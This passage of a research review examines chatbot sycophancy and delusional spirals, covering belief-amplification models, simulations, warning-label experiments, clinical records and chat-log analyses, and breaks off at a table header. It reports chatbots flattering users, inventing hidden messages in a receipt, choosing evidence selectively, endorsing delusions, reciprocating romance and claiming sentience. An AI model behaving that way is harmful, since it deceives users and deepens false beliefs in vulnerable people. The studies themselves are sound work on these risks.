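Because b and d are multiplied, escalation needs both. In mere mirroring, the chatbot echoes the user but has no effect on the user's belief, so b is zero. Mirroring can still look like escalation to someone who reads only the chatbot's half of the transcript. If the user starts at 1 and the chatbot at 0, with b = 0 and a strong echo of d = 0.9, the chatbot's expressed belief climbs to about 1.8 by the fourth round, while the user's falls to 0.41.

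A belief can also persist without being amplified. If b and d are both zero and a is 1, the user repeats the belief at the same strength forever, without any influence from the chatbot. A long transcript full of a delusion is therefore not enough to show amplification. The chatbot's messages must also affect what the user writes later, beyond what the user's own earlier messages would predict.

Self-consistency lowers the threshold for escalation. If e rises from 0.8 to 0.98, so that the chatbot hardly ever drops a claim, the product of b and d needs to exceed only 0.004. Values of 0.07 each would be enough, though the growth would be very slow.

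A user's belief can also weaken before it escalates. Suppose the influence is again the stronger one, but the user starts at 1 and the chatbot at 0, which is more realistic for a new conversation. The strength of the user's belief falls to 0.73 over the first three rounds because the chatbot has not yet picked up the belief, and it doesn't exceed its initial level until the eighth round. A test that stopped after five rounds would therefore show a weakened belief and miss the later escalation.

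In the model, a user who is easily swayed can still hold a belief that looks firm. Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychosis often "jump to conclusions", forming firm beliefs on very little evidence, perhaps because they give new information too much weight. That should also make them easy to talk out of their beliefs, yet delusions are by definition hard to shift. Suppose that a user's belief would halve each round on its own (a = 0.5), but that he is very open to what the chatbot writes (b = 0.6). With d = 0.3 and e = 0.8, the growth factor is again 1.1. His belief would look firm while the chatbot kept supplying it, and would fade quickly without the chatbot. This could describe some users who recover soon after they stop using the chatbot, but not people whose delusions persist after they stop.

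The linear model lets belief strength grow without limit, although nobody can be more than certain. It keeps the four coefficients fixed, although a user may come to trust the chatbot more or get tired. It tracks only the strength of a belief, so it doesn't capture how Brooks's remark about dimensions grew into a theory with a name and a patent proposal. If both parties start at zero, they stay there, so the model cannot explain where a belief comes from. It also omits outside influences such as brothers, colleagues and failed experiments, and it cannot represent a chatbot that pushes back or a user who holds a belief more firmly when contradicted.

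### A simulation with GPT-4o-mini

Dohnány and colleagues tested their hypothesis on simulated conversations, in which separate instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user and the chatbot. They wrote instructions for five kinds of user, who held paranoid beliefs about the workplace to varying degrees, and six kinds of chatbot. They ran each of the 30 pairings ten times, producing 300 conversations of ten turns each.

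Another instance of GPT-4o-mini rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. It rated the messages separately, so a calm reply wouldn't get a high score just for appearing in a paranoid conversation. Dohnány and colleagues then tested whether paranoia in one party's message predicted paranoia in the other's next message. Their regressions controlled for the pairing, the message's position in the conversation and the speaker's own earlier level of paranoia.

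The chatbot and the user influenced each other, with coefficients in the published version of 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot. In rating points, the first means that when the chatbot's message was one point more paranoid, the user's next message was about a third of a point more paranoid, other things being equal. The user-to-chatbot coefficient was also larger in the preprint, where the gap was wider (0.524 versus 0.365).

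The simulation is good evidence that the loop can run between two language models, but weak evidence about people, because it included none. The simulated user is itself a language model that adapts to its context, so it is likely to pick up the chatbot's tone. Dohnány and colleagues accept that the simulation provides little evidence about human thinking, but maintain that it shows how the chatbot adapts to a paranoid user.

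Even that more modest claim has a problem, because the chatbots were following instructions too. Their six personas ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing and were meant to imitate the styles a chatbot might develop over long use. This assumes that long use turns an ordinary chatbot into one that feeds paranoia, which is part of what the hypothesis is meant to explain. The statistical controls remove differences in the average level of paranoia between pairings, so the result isn't simply that paranoid personas wrote paranoid messages. But a chatbot told to reinforce paranoia will presumably also respond more strongly when the user's paranoia rises. An average over six personas can't show how the same model would behave without such instructions.

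There are also smaller problems. The same model wrote both sides of each conversation and graded them, so any quirk in how it expresses or recognizes paranoia could affect both the dialogue and the grades. Every conversation also began with the same missed lunch and lasted only ten turns, which is much shorter than Brooks's three weeks.

Finally, two positive coefficients are not enough to show that the belief escalates. The product of 0.374 and 0.450 is about 0.17. With this value in the linear model, and assuming both parties are equally persistent, the belief escalates only if each party would keep more than about 59 per cent of its belief's strength per round without the other's influence. This estimate is rough because the regressions were not designed for this use. Even so, it shows that studies of the loop need to report how persistent each party is, as well as how strongly it responds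 to the other.

### The amplification spiral

Dohnány and colleagues describe the whole loop, including biases in both the user and the chatbot. Augustin and colleagues focus on the chatbot and ask which features of its replies could build up a delusion. They propose that three characteristics converge in an "amplification spiral", a phrase they take from people who have been through such an episode.

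In linguistic alignment, the chatbot imitates the form of the user's language, such as word choice and sentence structure. Augustin and colleagues cite a study in which 16 language models adapted their message length and use of small grammatical words to their conversation partners. In a separate study of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, both sides adapted. The model adapted mostly in response to the user's first message, while users drifted towards the model's style more gradually.

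Hyperpersonalized generation concerns the content the chatbot produces, which is new material built from the user's own ideas, history and feelings, immediately and for as long as the user wants. Sycophancy, in this scheme, is the chatbot's stance of validating the user rather than challenging them.

They illustrate the difference with a case from the press. A man named Soelberg asked ChatGPT to scan a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. The reply began "Great eye", which is sycophancy. ChatGPT then claimed to find references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. This list combined people in his life with the themes of his delusion and gave him new things to fear, which simple agreement would not have done.

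The three characteristics are conceptually separable, since one can imagine each without the others. A chatbot could copy a user's slang while telling him that nobody is watching his house. It could use what it knows about his insomnia and his quarrel with his mother to explain why he is probably mistaken. It could also call his idea brilliant in words that would suit any idea. A developer might therefore reduce one characteristic while leaving the other two in place.

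However, the boundaries are less clear than the definitions suggest. Research on human conversation treats agreement on words, grammar and meaning as levels of one process, alignment. Augustin and colleagues assign words and grammar to linguistic alignment and meaning to hyperpersonalized generation, but they place "semantic leakage" under linguistic alignment, although it is about meaning. Semantic leakage occurs when an irrelevant detail in the user's message influences the content of the reply. For example, GPT-4o made a man a school bus driver when it was told that he likes yellow and asked to complete a sentence about his job.

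Emotional tone is similarly hard to classify. Augustin and colleagues report that a user of Gemini's voice feature panicked because he thought "Xia", his imagined romantic partner, was gone. Gemini, which usually gave longer replies, told him in short sentences that he had reached her and was not alone. Augustin and colleagues interpret the short sentences as a sign of linguistic alignment. But the reply also affirmed his belief that Xia existed, which is sycophancy, and addressed his particular fear, which looks like hyperpersonalized generation. If one short reply can count as all three, researchers will struggle to measure them separately in transcripts.

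An experiment could do better by varying one characteristic at a time, for example by giving every user equally agreeable replies but personalizing only half of them. Augustin and colleagues suspect that sycophancy may matter most, partly because there is already some evidence that it makes people more certain of their beliefs. They present the convergence of the three as a hypothesis that still needs testing, and they note that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

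Augustin and colleagues also consider their proposal compatible with bidirectional belief amplification. Alignment and sycophancy mostly describe the mirroring pathway, while hyperpersonalized generation may explain why the reinforcement pathway is so effective, since the user gets back more than he put in. None of the three covers a chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal also doesn't explain why only a small minority of users are affected. To explain that, they point to the user's circumstances, including lack of sleep, drug use, isolation and a family history of psychosis.

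## Why constant agreement can mislead even a rational user

Most explanations of delusional spirals involve some weakness in the user, such as confirmation bias, isolation or lack of sleep. In February 2026, Kartik Chandra and three colleagues at MIT and the University of Washington published a model of a user with none of these weaknesses. She doesn't want to be flattered, and she follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, perfectly when she revises her beliefs. In their simulations, an agreeable chatbot still made many such users nearly certain of something false.

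This result comes mostly from simulation, although news coverage such as The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* presents it as a proof. How far it applies to real users depends on its premises.

### One round of the conversation

The model is abstract, so an invented example may help. A user wonders whether a herbal supplement improves sleep. In fact it doesn't. The only evidence is a large number of small studies, each of which has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the right answer and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the wrong one. She starts at even odds and hears about the studies only from the chatbot. Each round has four steps:

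1. She voices an opinion, sampled from her current belief. If she is 70 per cent confident that the supplement works, she says so in about 70 per cent of such rounds.
2. The bot privately looks at k studies. In the simulations k is 2.
3. The bot reports one result. With probability 1 − π it picks a study at random and reports it truthfully. With probability π it gives whichever report will most increase her confidence in the opinion she has just voiced, and it may make the result up. The number π is the bot's sycophancy rate.
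4. She updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot picked a study at random.

A study is 1.5 times as likely to favor the supplement if the supplement works as if it doesn't (3/5 divided by 2/5). Each favorable report therefore multiplies her odds by 1.5, raising her confidence that the supplement works from 50 per cent to 60, then 69, then 77. An unfavorable report divides the odds by 1.5, so her confidence depends only on how many more misleading reports than accurate ones she has heard.

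Chandra and colleagues count a user as having spiraled if her confidence in the false view ever passes 99 per cent, or odds of 99 to 1. If she starts at even odds, eleven net misleading reports bring the odds to about 86 to 1, and a twelfth brings them to 130 to 1. A user who starts at 1 per cent confidence in the false view needs 23 net misleading reports, about twice as many.

A misleading report also makes the user more likely to voice the false view in the next round, and a sycophantic bot then gives her more support for it. This loop combines the reinforcement and mirroring pathways in a very simple form. The bot has no memory of its earlier claims, so self-consistency does not contribute to the loop.

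### How often the false belief wins

For each value of π, Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds. With an impartial bot, very few users spiraled, and those who did were misled because honest studies can come out wrong many times in a row by chance. The probability that misleading reports ever outnumber accurate ones by 12 is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8 per cent. The rate of spiraling rose with π and was significantly higher at π = 0.1 than with an impartial bot. At π = 1 it reached one half, because the bot's reports then contain no information about the supplement and the user becomes convinced of either view with equal probability.

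*The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) rebuilt the model with 50-round conversations and found a similar curve. At π = 0.8, 44.5 per cent of users were deluded, rising to 50.6 per cent at π = 1.

Chandra and colleagues also tried a bot that makes things up without regard to the user's opinion. It caused some spirals too, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic bot at every value of π above zero. Errors unrelated to the user's opinion tend to cancel out over a long conversation, while sycophantic errors build up because each one makes another in the same direction more likely.

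The table shows how the chance that the next report will support the false view depends on how strongly she already believes it. The figures are calculated from the model's rules, not taken from published results. Both sycophantic bots flatter in every round (π = 1), but the one in the last column can report only real studies.

| Her confidence in the false view | Impartial bot | Sycophant that can invent results | Sycophant limited to real results |
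|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 1% | 16% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 35% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| 75% | 40% | 75% | 52% |
| 99% | 40% | 99% | 64% |

An impartial bot misleads the user in 40 per cent of rounds whatever she thinks, so in the long run she comes to believe the truth. The sycophantic bot that invents evidence misleads her more often than that once her confidence in the false view is above 40 per cent. Below that level it misleads her less often, because it also agrees with her when she is right.

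### Misled by true statements

An obvious remedy is to stop the bot from making things up, for instance by having it find and cite sources. Chandra and colleagues modeled such a bot as a "factual" sycophant, which reports only real results but still chooses the one that best supports the user's opinion.

With two studies to choose from, the bot has a 64 per cent chance (1 minus 3/5 × 3/5) of finding at least one that favors the supplement, even though the supplement is useless. In the other 36 per cent of cases it has to report a result she won't like, which is why the remedy helps. Over an unlimited conversation with π = 1, the model's rules imply that about 15 per cent of users would pass the 99 per cent line, compared with half for the bot that can invent results.

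Restricting the bot to true reports doesn't eliminate the effect, because the user still draws the wrong conclusion from them. She assumes each study was picked at random, when the bot actually chose whichever of two studies agreed with her more. In the simulations, the factual bot still caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one, again starting at π = 0.1.

There is some evidence that selective truth misleads people as well. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had 557 people try to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 with the help of a chatbot that supplied further sequences. The rule was that all three numbers are even. If someone guessed "goes up by two" and then saw 8-10-12, the new sequence fit the real rule but did not expose the mistake.

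Of the people who saw random sequences of even numbers, 29.5 per cent found the rule, compared with 5.9 per cent of those who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot with no instructions about which sequences to choose. Over the three rounds, confidence rose slightly in the ordinary chatbot group but fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale in the random group. When a chatbot was told to make people feel clever, but not which examples to give, 11.8 per cent found the rule, so they did no worse than people using the ordinary chatbot. This suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the praise.

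The experiment was short, and people had far less at stake in the puzzle than in a belief they would risk a career on. People in the random group were also more likely to drop out before giving a final confidence rating, so the gap in confidence is less certain than the gap in discovery.

### Warning the user

The other remedy is to tell users that chatbots flatter. Chandra and colleagues' "informed" user knows how the bot works but not how sycophantic it is. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, and in each round she updates her beliefs about the supplement and the bot together.

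Suppose she currently thinks the bot flatters half the time, and she has just said the supplement works. The bot will agree with probability 0.8 if she is right (0.5 for flattery, plus half of 3/5) and 0.7 if she is wrong. Agreement therefore multiplies her odds by only 8/7, or about 1.14. If her estimate of π stayed the same, she would need 35 agreements in a row to pass 99 per cent, instead of 12. Disagreement still counts in full, because the bot never disagrees when it is flattering.

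Informed users spiraled much less often at every value of π. Their rate was still significantly above the impartial baseline for values from 0.1 to 0.5, but it fell again from about 0.6, because users soon detect a bot that agrees with nearly everything. Moderate sycophancy is harder to detect, and users have good reason to listen to a bot that is often honest.

Combining the remedies doesn't eliminate the problem either. With an informed user and a factual bot, the rate was significantly above baseline from π = 0.2, and the factual bot misled informed users more often than the bot that invents results. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selective truth leaves fewer statistical traces. Another possible reason is that the factual bot can agree only when it has found a supporting study, so its agreement is better evidence and the user is right to give it more weight. At an estimated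 π of one half, each agreement multiplies her odds by 1.38, and 15 in a row would be enough.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Someone who reasons perfectly and knows she is being manipulated can still be manipulated. Economists study this as Bayesian persuasion. In the standard example, from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor faces a judge who will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate and must then report the result honestly.

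The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. It incriminates 60 per cent of defendants, half of them guilty and half innocent, and the judge convicts them all even though she knows exactly how he designed it. Bayes' rule requires only that her estimates of the probability of guilt average 30 per cent, the share of defendants who are guilty. They do, because her estimate is 50 per cent for each defendant she convicts and zero for the rest.

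A sycophantic bot also controls which evidence the user sees. Unlike the prosecutor, who always wants the same verdict, it pushes toward whatever opinion the user expressed last. A naive user is worse off than the judge because she is wrong about how the evidence reaches her. Her beliefs therefore don't have to average out to a sensible value, and half of all naive users can end up certain of a falsehood.

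The comparison also shows how small the risk is for an informed user. The judge convicts so many innocent people because she needs to be only 50 per cent sure of guilt. If she required 99 per cent, the prosecutor could get at most about 0.4 per cent of the innocent convicted. The same reasoning applies to an informed user who starts at even odds and understands the bot correctly. Averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible, her chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of the false view can't exceed 1 in 99. In Konigsberg's simulations it stayed below 0.2 per cent.

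The alarming figures come from a user who calculates perfectly but trusts a source she shouldn't. Calling her rational is fair only if it was reasonable to trust the bot. Chandra and colleagues answer that small rates matter at this scale, since 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million people. But the model's rates aren't forecasts, because the same calculation implies that a completely impartial bot would delude nearly eight million.

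Konigsberg argues that informed users remain a danger to others. In his extension, each user goes on to talk for ten rounds with a friend who trusts her. If the bot was fully sycophantic rather than impartial, the friend ends up 11.4 percentage points less confident in the truth when the user is naive, and 9.8 points less confident when the user is informed. Konigsberg's explanation is that the informed user's bias sounds moderate, so the friend doesn't guard against it. However, the friend in his model treats everything she hears as honest, so she wouldn't guard against a stronger bias either. A simpler explanation is that the informed user has learned almost nothing from a useless bot and so has almost nothing to pass on. The friend is worse off for missing out on the truth, but it's misleading to call this contagion.

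### What a warning does to real people

Real warnings look much less effective than the model suggests. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their conduct as reasonable and justified. Throughout the eight-turn chat, some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. For others, the banner added that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

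Both warnings made people trust the chatbot a little less and rate it as less objective. Neither reliably changed how right people thought they were, or whether they intended to apologize or make amends. A banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on any measure.

The estimates do not rule out a small benefit. On people's sense of being in the right, they are compatible with an improvement of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation, slightly more than the smallest effect the researchers had set out to detect. Even so, the result contrasts sharply with the model, where an informed user finds it easiest to recognize the flattery when the chatbot takes the user's side throughout, as this one did.

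Perhaps the participants didn't think the warning applied to them. Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that the labels left people feeling just as understood and cared for as before, and the influence may work through that feeling. The model's informed user does much more than read a warning, because she works out how likely a flatterer would have been to give each reply and discounts it by exactly the right amount. Allan Brooks suspected that the chatbot was flattering him, but he had no such method to correct for it.

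### Starting from doubt

The even starting odds matter more than any other setting. Few people would give even odds to the idea that they have overturned mathematics or that a security agency is watching them. If the user starts out giving the false view a 1 per cent chance, she voices it in only about one round in a hundred. In the other 99, a sycophantic bot agrees with her that it is false, which makes her still less likely to voice it next time.

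Under these rules, sycophancy protects a user who begins skeptical of the false view. From that starting point, a naive user with a fully sycophantic bot has less than a one in a trillion chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of the false view, compared with about 1 in 11,000 with an impartial bot.

This may not hold in real conversations, for at least two reasons. First, people don't necessarily voice opinions in proportion to how much they believe them. A man may keep asking about surveillance because it scares him, even if he thinks it unlikely. If he brought it up in half of all rounds regardless of his belief, a fully sycophantic bot would increase his confidence in it from 1 per cent to 99 per cent within 100 rounds about 2 per cent of the time.

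The belief itself can also change during the conversation. Konigsberg notes as a limitation that his model covers only a single yes-or-no question, while real beliefs depend on one another. Brooks began with a remark about dimensions that was vague enough to be given a 50% chance of being true, and each later claim may have seemed a modest step from the one before. This gradual change is probably the better explanation of grandiose delusions, but neither model represents it.

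### Repetition, outside evidence and a single crossing

The naive user treats every reply as new evidence. Batista and Griffiths analyze the same mistake with a milder bot, which assumes the user's stated view is true and generates an example to match. In the supplement example, a user who is 60 per cent confident would get a favorable report 52 per cent of the time, raising their confidence to 69 per cent. Otherwise, it would fall to 50 per cent. Average confidence across many users stays at 60 per cent, but individual users become more and more certain of one answer or the other without learning anything.

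A real chatbot often rephrases a point it has already made. A dozen versions of one argument provide about as much evidence as one, so a user who noticed the repetition would stop updating their beliefs. Whether people notice is a psychological question that the models can't answer.

They also give the user no other source of information. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a user who was 99 per cent sure of the false view would need about five independent, honestly chosen studies for every reply from a fully sycophantic bot that invents evidence to keep her confidence from rising. If the sycophantic bot reported only facts, she would need between one and two studies per reply.

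Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, explore the effect of outside evidence using a model borrowed from physics, in which belief drifts continuously between two poles. The strength of the feedback is how much the bot echoes the user multiplied by how much the user enjoys it. If the user has no initial leaning, weak feedback lets the belief settle back to even odds. Above a critical strength, even odds become unstable and the belief moves toward one pole or the other. Strong enough genuine evidence can then pull a user out of a false belief, while weaker evidence only changes how firmly she holds it. But if the bot selects evidence to suit her current view, the evidence adds to the feedback. To help, information must be selected independently of what she already thinks. Ghosh and colleagues don't estimate any of these strengths from real conversations,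 so the critical strength is unknown.

Chandra and colleagues keep π constant, although a chatbot's sycophancy may change as its context grows. A change would matter especially for the informed user, who could decide early that the bot was honest and then be slow to notice that it no longer was.

Finally, a user counts as deluded if her confidence in a false belief passes 99 per cent even once. At π = 0.1, a user who has just crossed that threshold will hear a misleading report only about 46 per cent of the time, so on average she drifts back towards the truth. In the model, a false belief sustains itself only if π is above about 0.17, or above about 0.42 for a factual bot. The significant results at π = 0.1 therefore largely reflect temporary episodes, which are not delusions in the psychiatric sense because the belief soon gives way to evidence.

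### An experiment that points the other way

The most serious challenge to the model comes from a study of ordinary decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then decided, in some cases after chatting with an AI. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it.

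Even so, the chats moved people away from their initial leanings and brought the choices of opposing groups closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted the opposite. A version instructed to be more sycophantic weakened the effect, so sycophancy did work against convergence, as expected. But even that version didn't push people significantly further apart than having no chat.

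In the model, each reply is a single report for or against. Real replies can contain several arguments, and a chatbot that favors the user's side may still mention something she hadn't considered. Conlon and Schwardmann think this is why the chats made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

This is good evidence against ordinary sycophancy usually making people more extreme, but weaker evidence against delusional spirals. The participants had brief chats about unfamiliar problems, and probably few cared much about their first answer. The model also predicts that most users will end up with the truth at moderate sycophancy. At π = 0.5, about three in ten naive users would eventually cross the threshold for false certainty. The average over 1,500 people could improve while a few got much worse, and a single short chat would leave little time for that to show.

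## Does the chatbot change the user's beliefs or only echo them?

Constant agreement from a chatbot might mislead users without explaining the reported cases. The people in those cases may already have been falling ill and used a chatbot simply because it was available. If so, they would have spiraled anyway, probably with a different theme, and the chatbot's endorsements would be a symptom of the illness rather than a cause.

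### Delusions before chatbots

Carlbring and Andersson (2025) point out in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* that people with psychosis have long built books, films, music and new technology into their delusions. Patients have believed that radio, then television, then websites were sending them messages. Carlbring and Andersson therefore see "AI psychosis" as a familiar illness in contemporary form. Nielsen and Osler make much the same argument under the heading "old wine in new bottles", a phrase they take from earlier psychiatric work.

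Hospital records support the idea that delusions take their content from the surrounding culture. *'The algorithm is hacked'* (Burns, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of over a century of Slovenian records, which found that delusions of outside control became more common once radio and television were widespread. At an American institution, patients' delusions featured syphilis in the early 1900s, Germans during the Second World War, and spies and Communists during the Cold War.

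Burns and colleagues also went through the notes of 228 adults who attended a day program for psychotic disorders at the University of California, Los Angeles, between December 2016 and May 2024. Of the 201 patients with delusions, 104 (51.7 per cent) had worked new technology into them. Forty believed that someone had hacked their phone, computer or WiFi. Eleven thought, like the hero of *The Truman Show*, that their life was a television program. The odds that a patient had a technology delusion rose by about 15 per cent a year, though the data are compatible with anything from 1 to 31 per cent, and the staff may have asked about technology more often as time went on. (A demographic comparison in the same paper counts only 77 patients with technology delusions, so the exact share is uncertain.)

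Most of those patients came to the program before ChatGPT existed. If half of all patients with delusions were already including phones and social media in them, some would have gone on to include chatbots anyway, so a few alarming transcripts are weak evidence that chatbots change users' beliefs.

However, this evidence is about the content of delusions. It shows that a person who would once have feared Communists may now fear hackers, but not whether a technology makes more people ill or makes their illness worse. Carlbring and Andersson don't claim that it does, and they concede that chatbots may change the risk, because books and films do not converse. One of the Los Angeles patients thought Instagram was "responding to her thoughts in real time", which was a delusion, but a chatbot does respond in real time to the thoughts a user types.

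### Patients in their first episode

The skeptic's best clinical evidence comes from the search of Vanderbilt's patient records reported in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026). Seventeen of the 28 patients with chatbot-linked psychosis (61 per cent) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 psychotic patients who had used chatbots harmlessly, for instance to look up recipes, and 8 of the 28 who had delusions about AI but no record of using it. The chatbot-linked patients were young, with a median age of 27.5, and 25 of them had a history of psychiatric medication.

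We would expect this if the illness came first. People on the edge of psychosis often sleep badly, see significance everywhere and feel a strong need to talk about it, and a chatbot will answer at any hour. Their doctors would then find chatbot use at the center of the episode even if it had contributed nothing. Bergson and colleagues classified only three of the 28 cases as "catalyst", meaning that the chatbot set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person. One of the researchers who devised that category told the Harvard Gazette that such a case is very hard to prove.

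The same figures would also fit a chatbot that does real harm while a belief is still new. A belief that is a few weeks old may be easier to strengthen than one a patient has held for ten years, and Bergson and colleagues suggest that patients are particularly vulnerable in the early phase of psychosis. They also note that 24 of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. But chatbot use was growing anyway, and they don't treat the timing as evidence of cause.

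They placed no patient in the "coauthor" category, which covers harmful stories that develop through back-and-forth dialogue and is the closest match to belief amplification. This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it appears, because a clinician might note that a patient talks to ChatGPT all night but is unlikely to record who introduced which idea. The psychiatrist Karthik Sarma calls this a "chicken and egg" problem in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, and he and his colleagues are turning to the conversations themselves.

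### Nineteen people's chat logs

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), a group based mainly at Stanford, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people across 4,761 conversations. Some participants answered a public survey, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. Allan Brooks helped connect the researchers with participants.

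The participants, or in some cases their relatives, had reported psychological harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The study therefore has no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Just three people supplied 57 per cent of the messages.

Moore and colleagues read samples of the messages and drew up 28 codes for things to count, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. There were too many messages to code by hand, so they had Google's Gemini 3 Flash read each message along with the three before it and score from 0 to 10 how well the message fit a code. For most codes, a score of 7 counted as a match.

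Moore and colleagues then checked 560 of the model's decisions, with three people judging each. Agreement among the people was 0.613 on the kappa scale, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The model's agreement with the majority was nearly as good, at 0.566. Its usual mistake was to flag too many messages, and the majority rejected 116 of its 299 flags. Half of the sample had been picked because the model flagged those messages. The model did worse on the other half, which was chosen at random, and people rejected 30 of its 49 flags there.

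Those figures pool all 28 codes. The code that matters most here is endorsing a delusion. Mehta and colleagues report that people confirmed 67 per cent of the user messages and 75 per cent of the chatbot messages that the model flagged for it. The model flagged about four-fifths of the messages that people would have flagged.

The model labelled 15.3 per cent of users' messages and 28.6 per cent of chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion. If its error rates were the same throughout, the true shares would be about 13 and 26 per cent. Chatbots write much longer messages, as ChatGPT did with Brooks, and a longer message has more room for at least one sentence that endorses a delusion. Their higher share therefore doesn't show that the chatbots led and the users followed.

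Individual cases support both answers. One participant came to believe in a way of seeing into the future, based on a chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics. Another cited articles and friends' accounts as evidence against AI sentience, but the chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something others wanted to suppress. Neither chatbot seems to have only echoed the user. A third participant, however, supplied much of the material by pasting in a large amount of text about AI consciousness and superintelligence.

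Moore and colleagues also found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, which looks like mirroring. It was also 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. This goes beyond mirroring because it gives the user a reason to take the romance seriously.

Moore and colleagues found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average as it did after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, it ran over 50 per cent longer. This shows that romance and claims of sentience are typical of long conversations, but it can't show that they keep people talking, because the calculation compares messages at the same relative point in their conversations. A message at the halfway point, for example,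 has as much conversation behind it as ahead of it, so if more follows, the whole conversation must have been longer. Moore and colleagues accept that these topics could be either a cause or a result of heavy use.

### Who influences whom

Mehta and colleagues used almost the same set of messages to ask whether knowing what the chatbot wrote helps predict a user's next message, beyond what can be predicted from when the user has endorsed delusions so far.

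Economists call this kind of predictive help Granger causality, which is weaker than ordinary causation. A falling barometer helps to predict a storm, even for someone who already knows the recent weather, but it doesn't cause the storm. Still, if the chatbot's messages didn't help with prediction at all, it would be hard to argue that they had much influence.

The model works a little like a set of leaky buckets, one for each of the loop's four pathways. When the user or the chatbot endorses a delusion, one unit goes into each bucket whose pathway starts with that speaker. A fixed fraction leaks out at every turn. The fuller the buckets whose pathways lead to a speaker, the more likely that speaker's next message is to endorse a delusion. All the buckets are empty at the start of a new conversation.

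In symbols, with 1 for chatbot to user, 2 for user to user, 3 for user to chatbot and 4 for chatbot to chatbot:

log-odds that the user endorses = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

log-odds that the chatbot endorses = α′ + β₃z₃ + β₄z₄

Each z is the level in one bucket, and each β is how much a unit of it matters. The constants α and α′ give the starting tendency of each speaker, before anyone has endorsed anything. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.) If n new endorsements have arrived since the speaker's last turn, the level changes according to

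new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + n),

where λ sets the speed of the leak. Half of the influence is gone after ln 2 / λ turns. The α and β values can differ from one participant to another, while λ is the same for all.

The table gives the average estimates. Its fourth column is calculated from the two before it.

| Pathway | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | One endorsement multiplies the odds for the next message by | Average influence over all messages (log-odds) |
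|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.7 | 0.38 |
| User to user | 1.01 | 2.40 | 2.1 | 0.39 |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 3.5 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to chatbot | 1.25 | 2.52 | 2.6 | 1.09 |

Mehta and colleagues conclude that users have a strong but brief influence on chatbots, while chatbots have a weaker but longer-lasting influence on users. This is right, but the raw figures of 5.68 for the user and 1.25 for the chatbot exaggerate the difference in strength. The leak applies once before the next message and, with a half-life of 0.46 turns, leaves only 22 per cent of the user's influence. At the moment of reply, the user's effect on the log-odds is two to three times the chatbot's, rather than four or five times, and by the third turn the chatbot's effect is larger.

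Mehta and colleagues also fitted the model without the chatbot-to-user pathway, so that the chatbot could echo the user's delusions but not influence them. This version fitted the data worse (likelihood-ratio χ² = 2988.49). The test has three degrees of freedom because removing the pathway removes three parameters: its average strength, how much that strength varies between people, and its rate of decay. If the pathway had no effect, the statistic would exceed about 16 only once in a thousand times.

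The figure of nearly 3,000 is large partly because it grows with the amount of data, and there were about 181,000 user messages. On average, the full model gave each observed outcome a probability only about 0.8 per cent higher than the reduced model did. The test therefore shows very clearly that an association exists, but it is a poor guide to its size, which the fourth column of the table shows better. An average participant endorses a delusion in about 5 per cent of messages when there are no earlier endorsements, and in about 8 per cent after one endorsement from the chatbot.

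### How brief influences add up

An influence that halves in less than one turn could still help sustain a spiral of several weeks. Such influences add up when endorsements come in quick succession, and each speaker's self-influence fades more slowly.

The table below shows the chance that a speaker's next message endorses a delusion after an unbroken run of endorsements. These figures are calculated from the average estimates and are not a published result.

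| Endorsements in a row | User, if only the user has endorsed | User, if the chatbot has too | Chatbot, if only the chatbot has endorsed |
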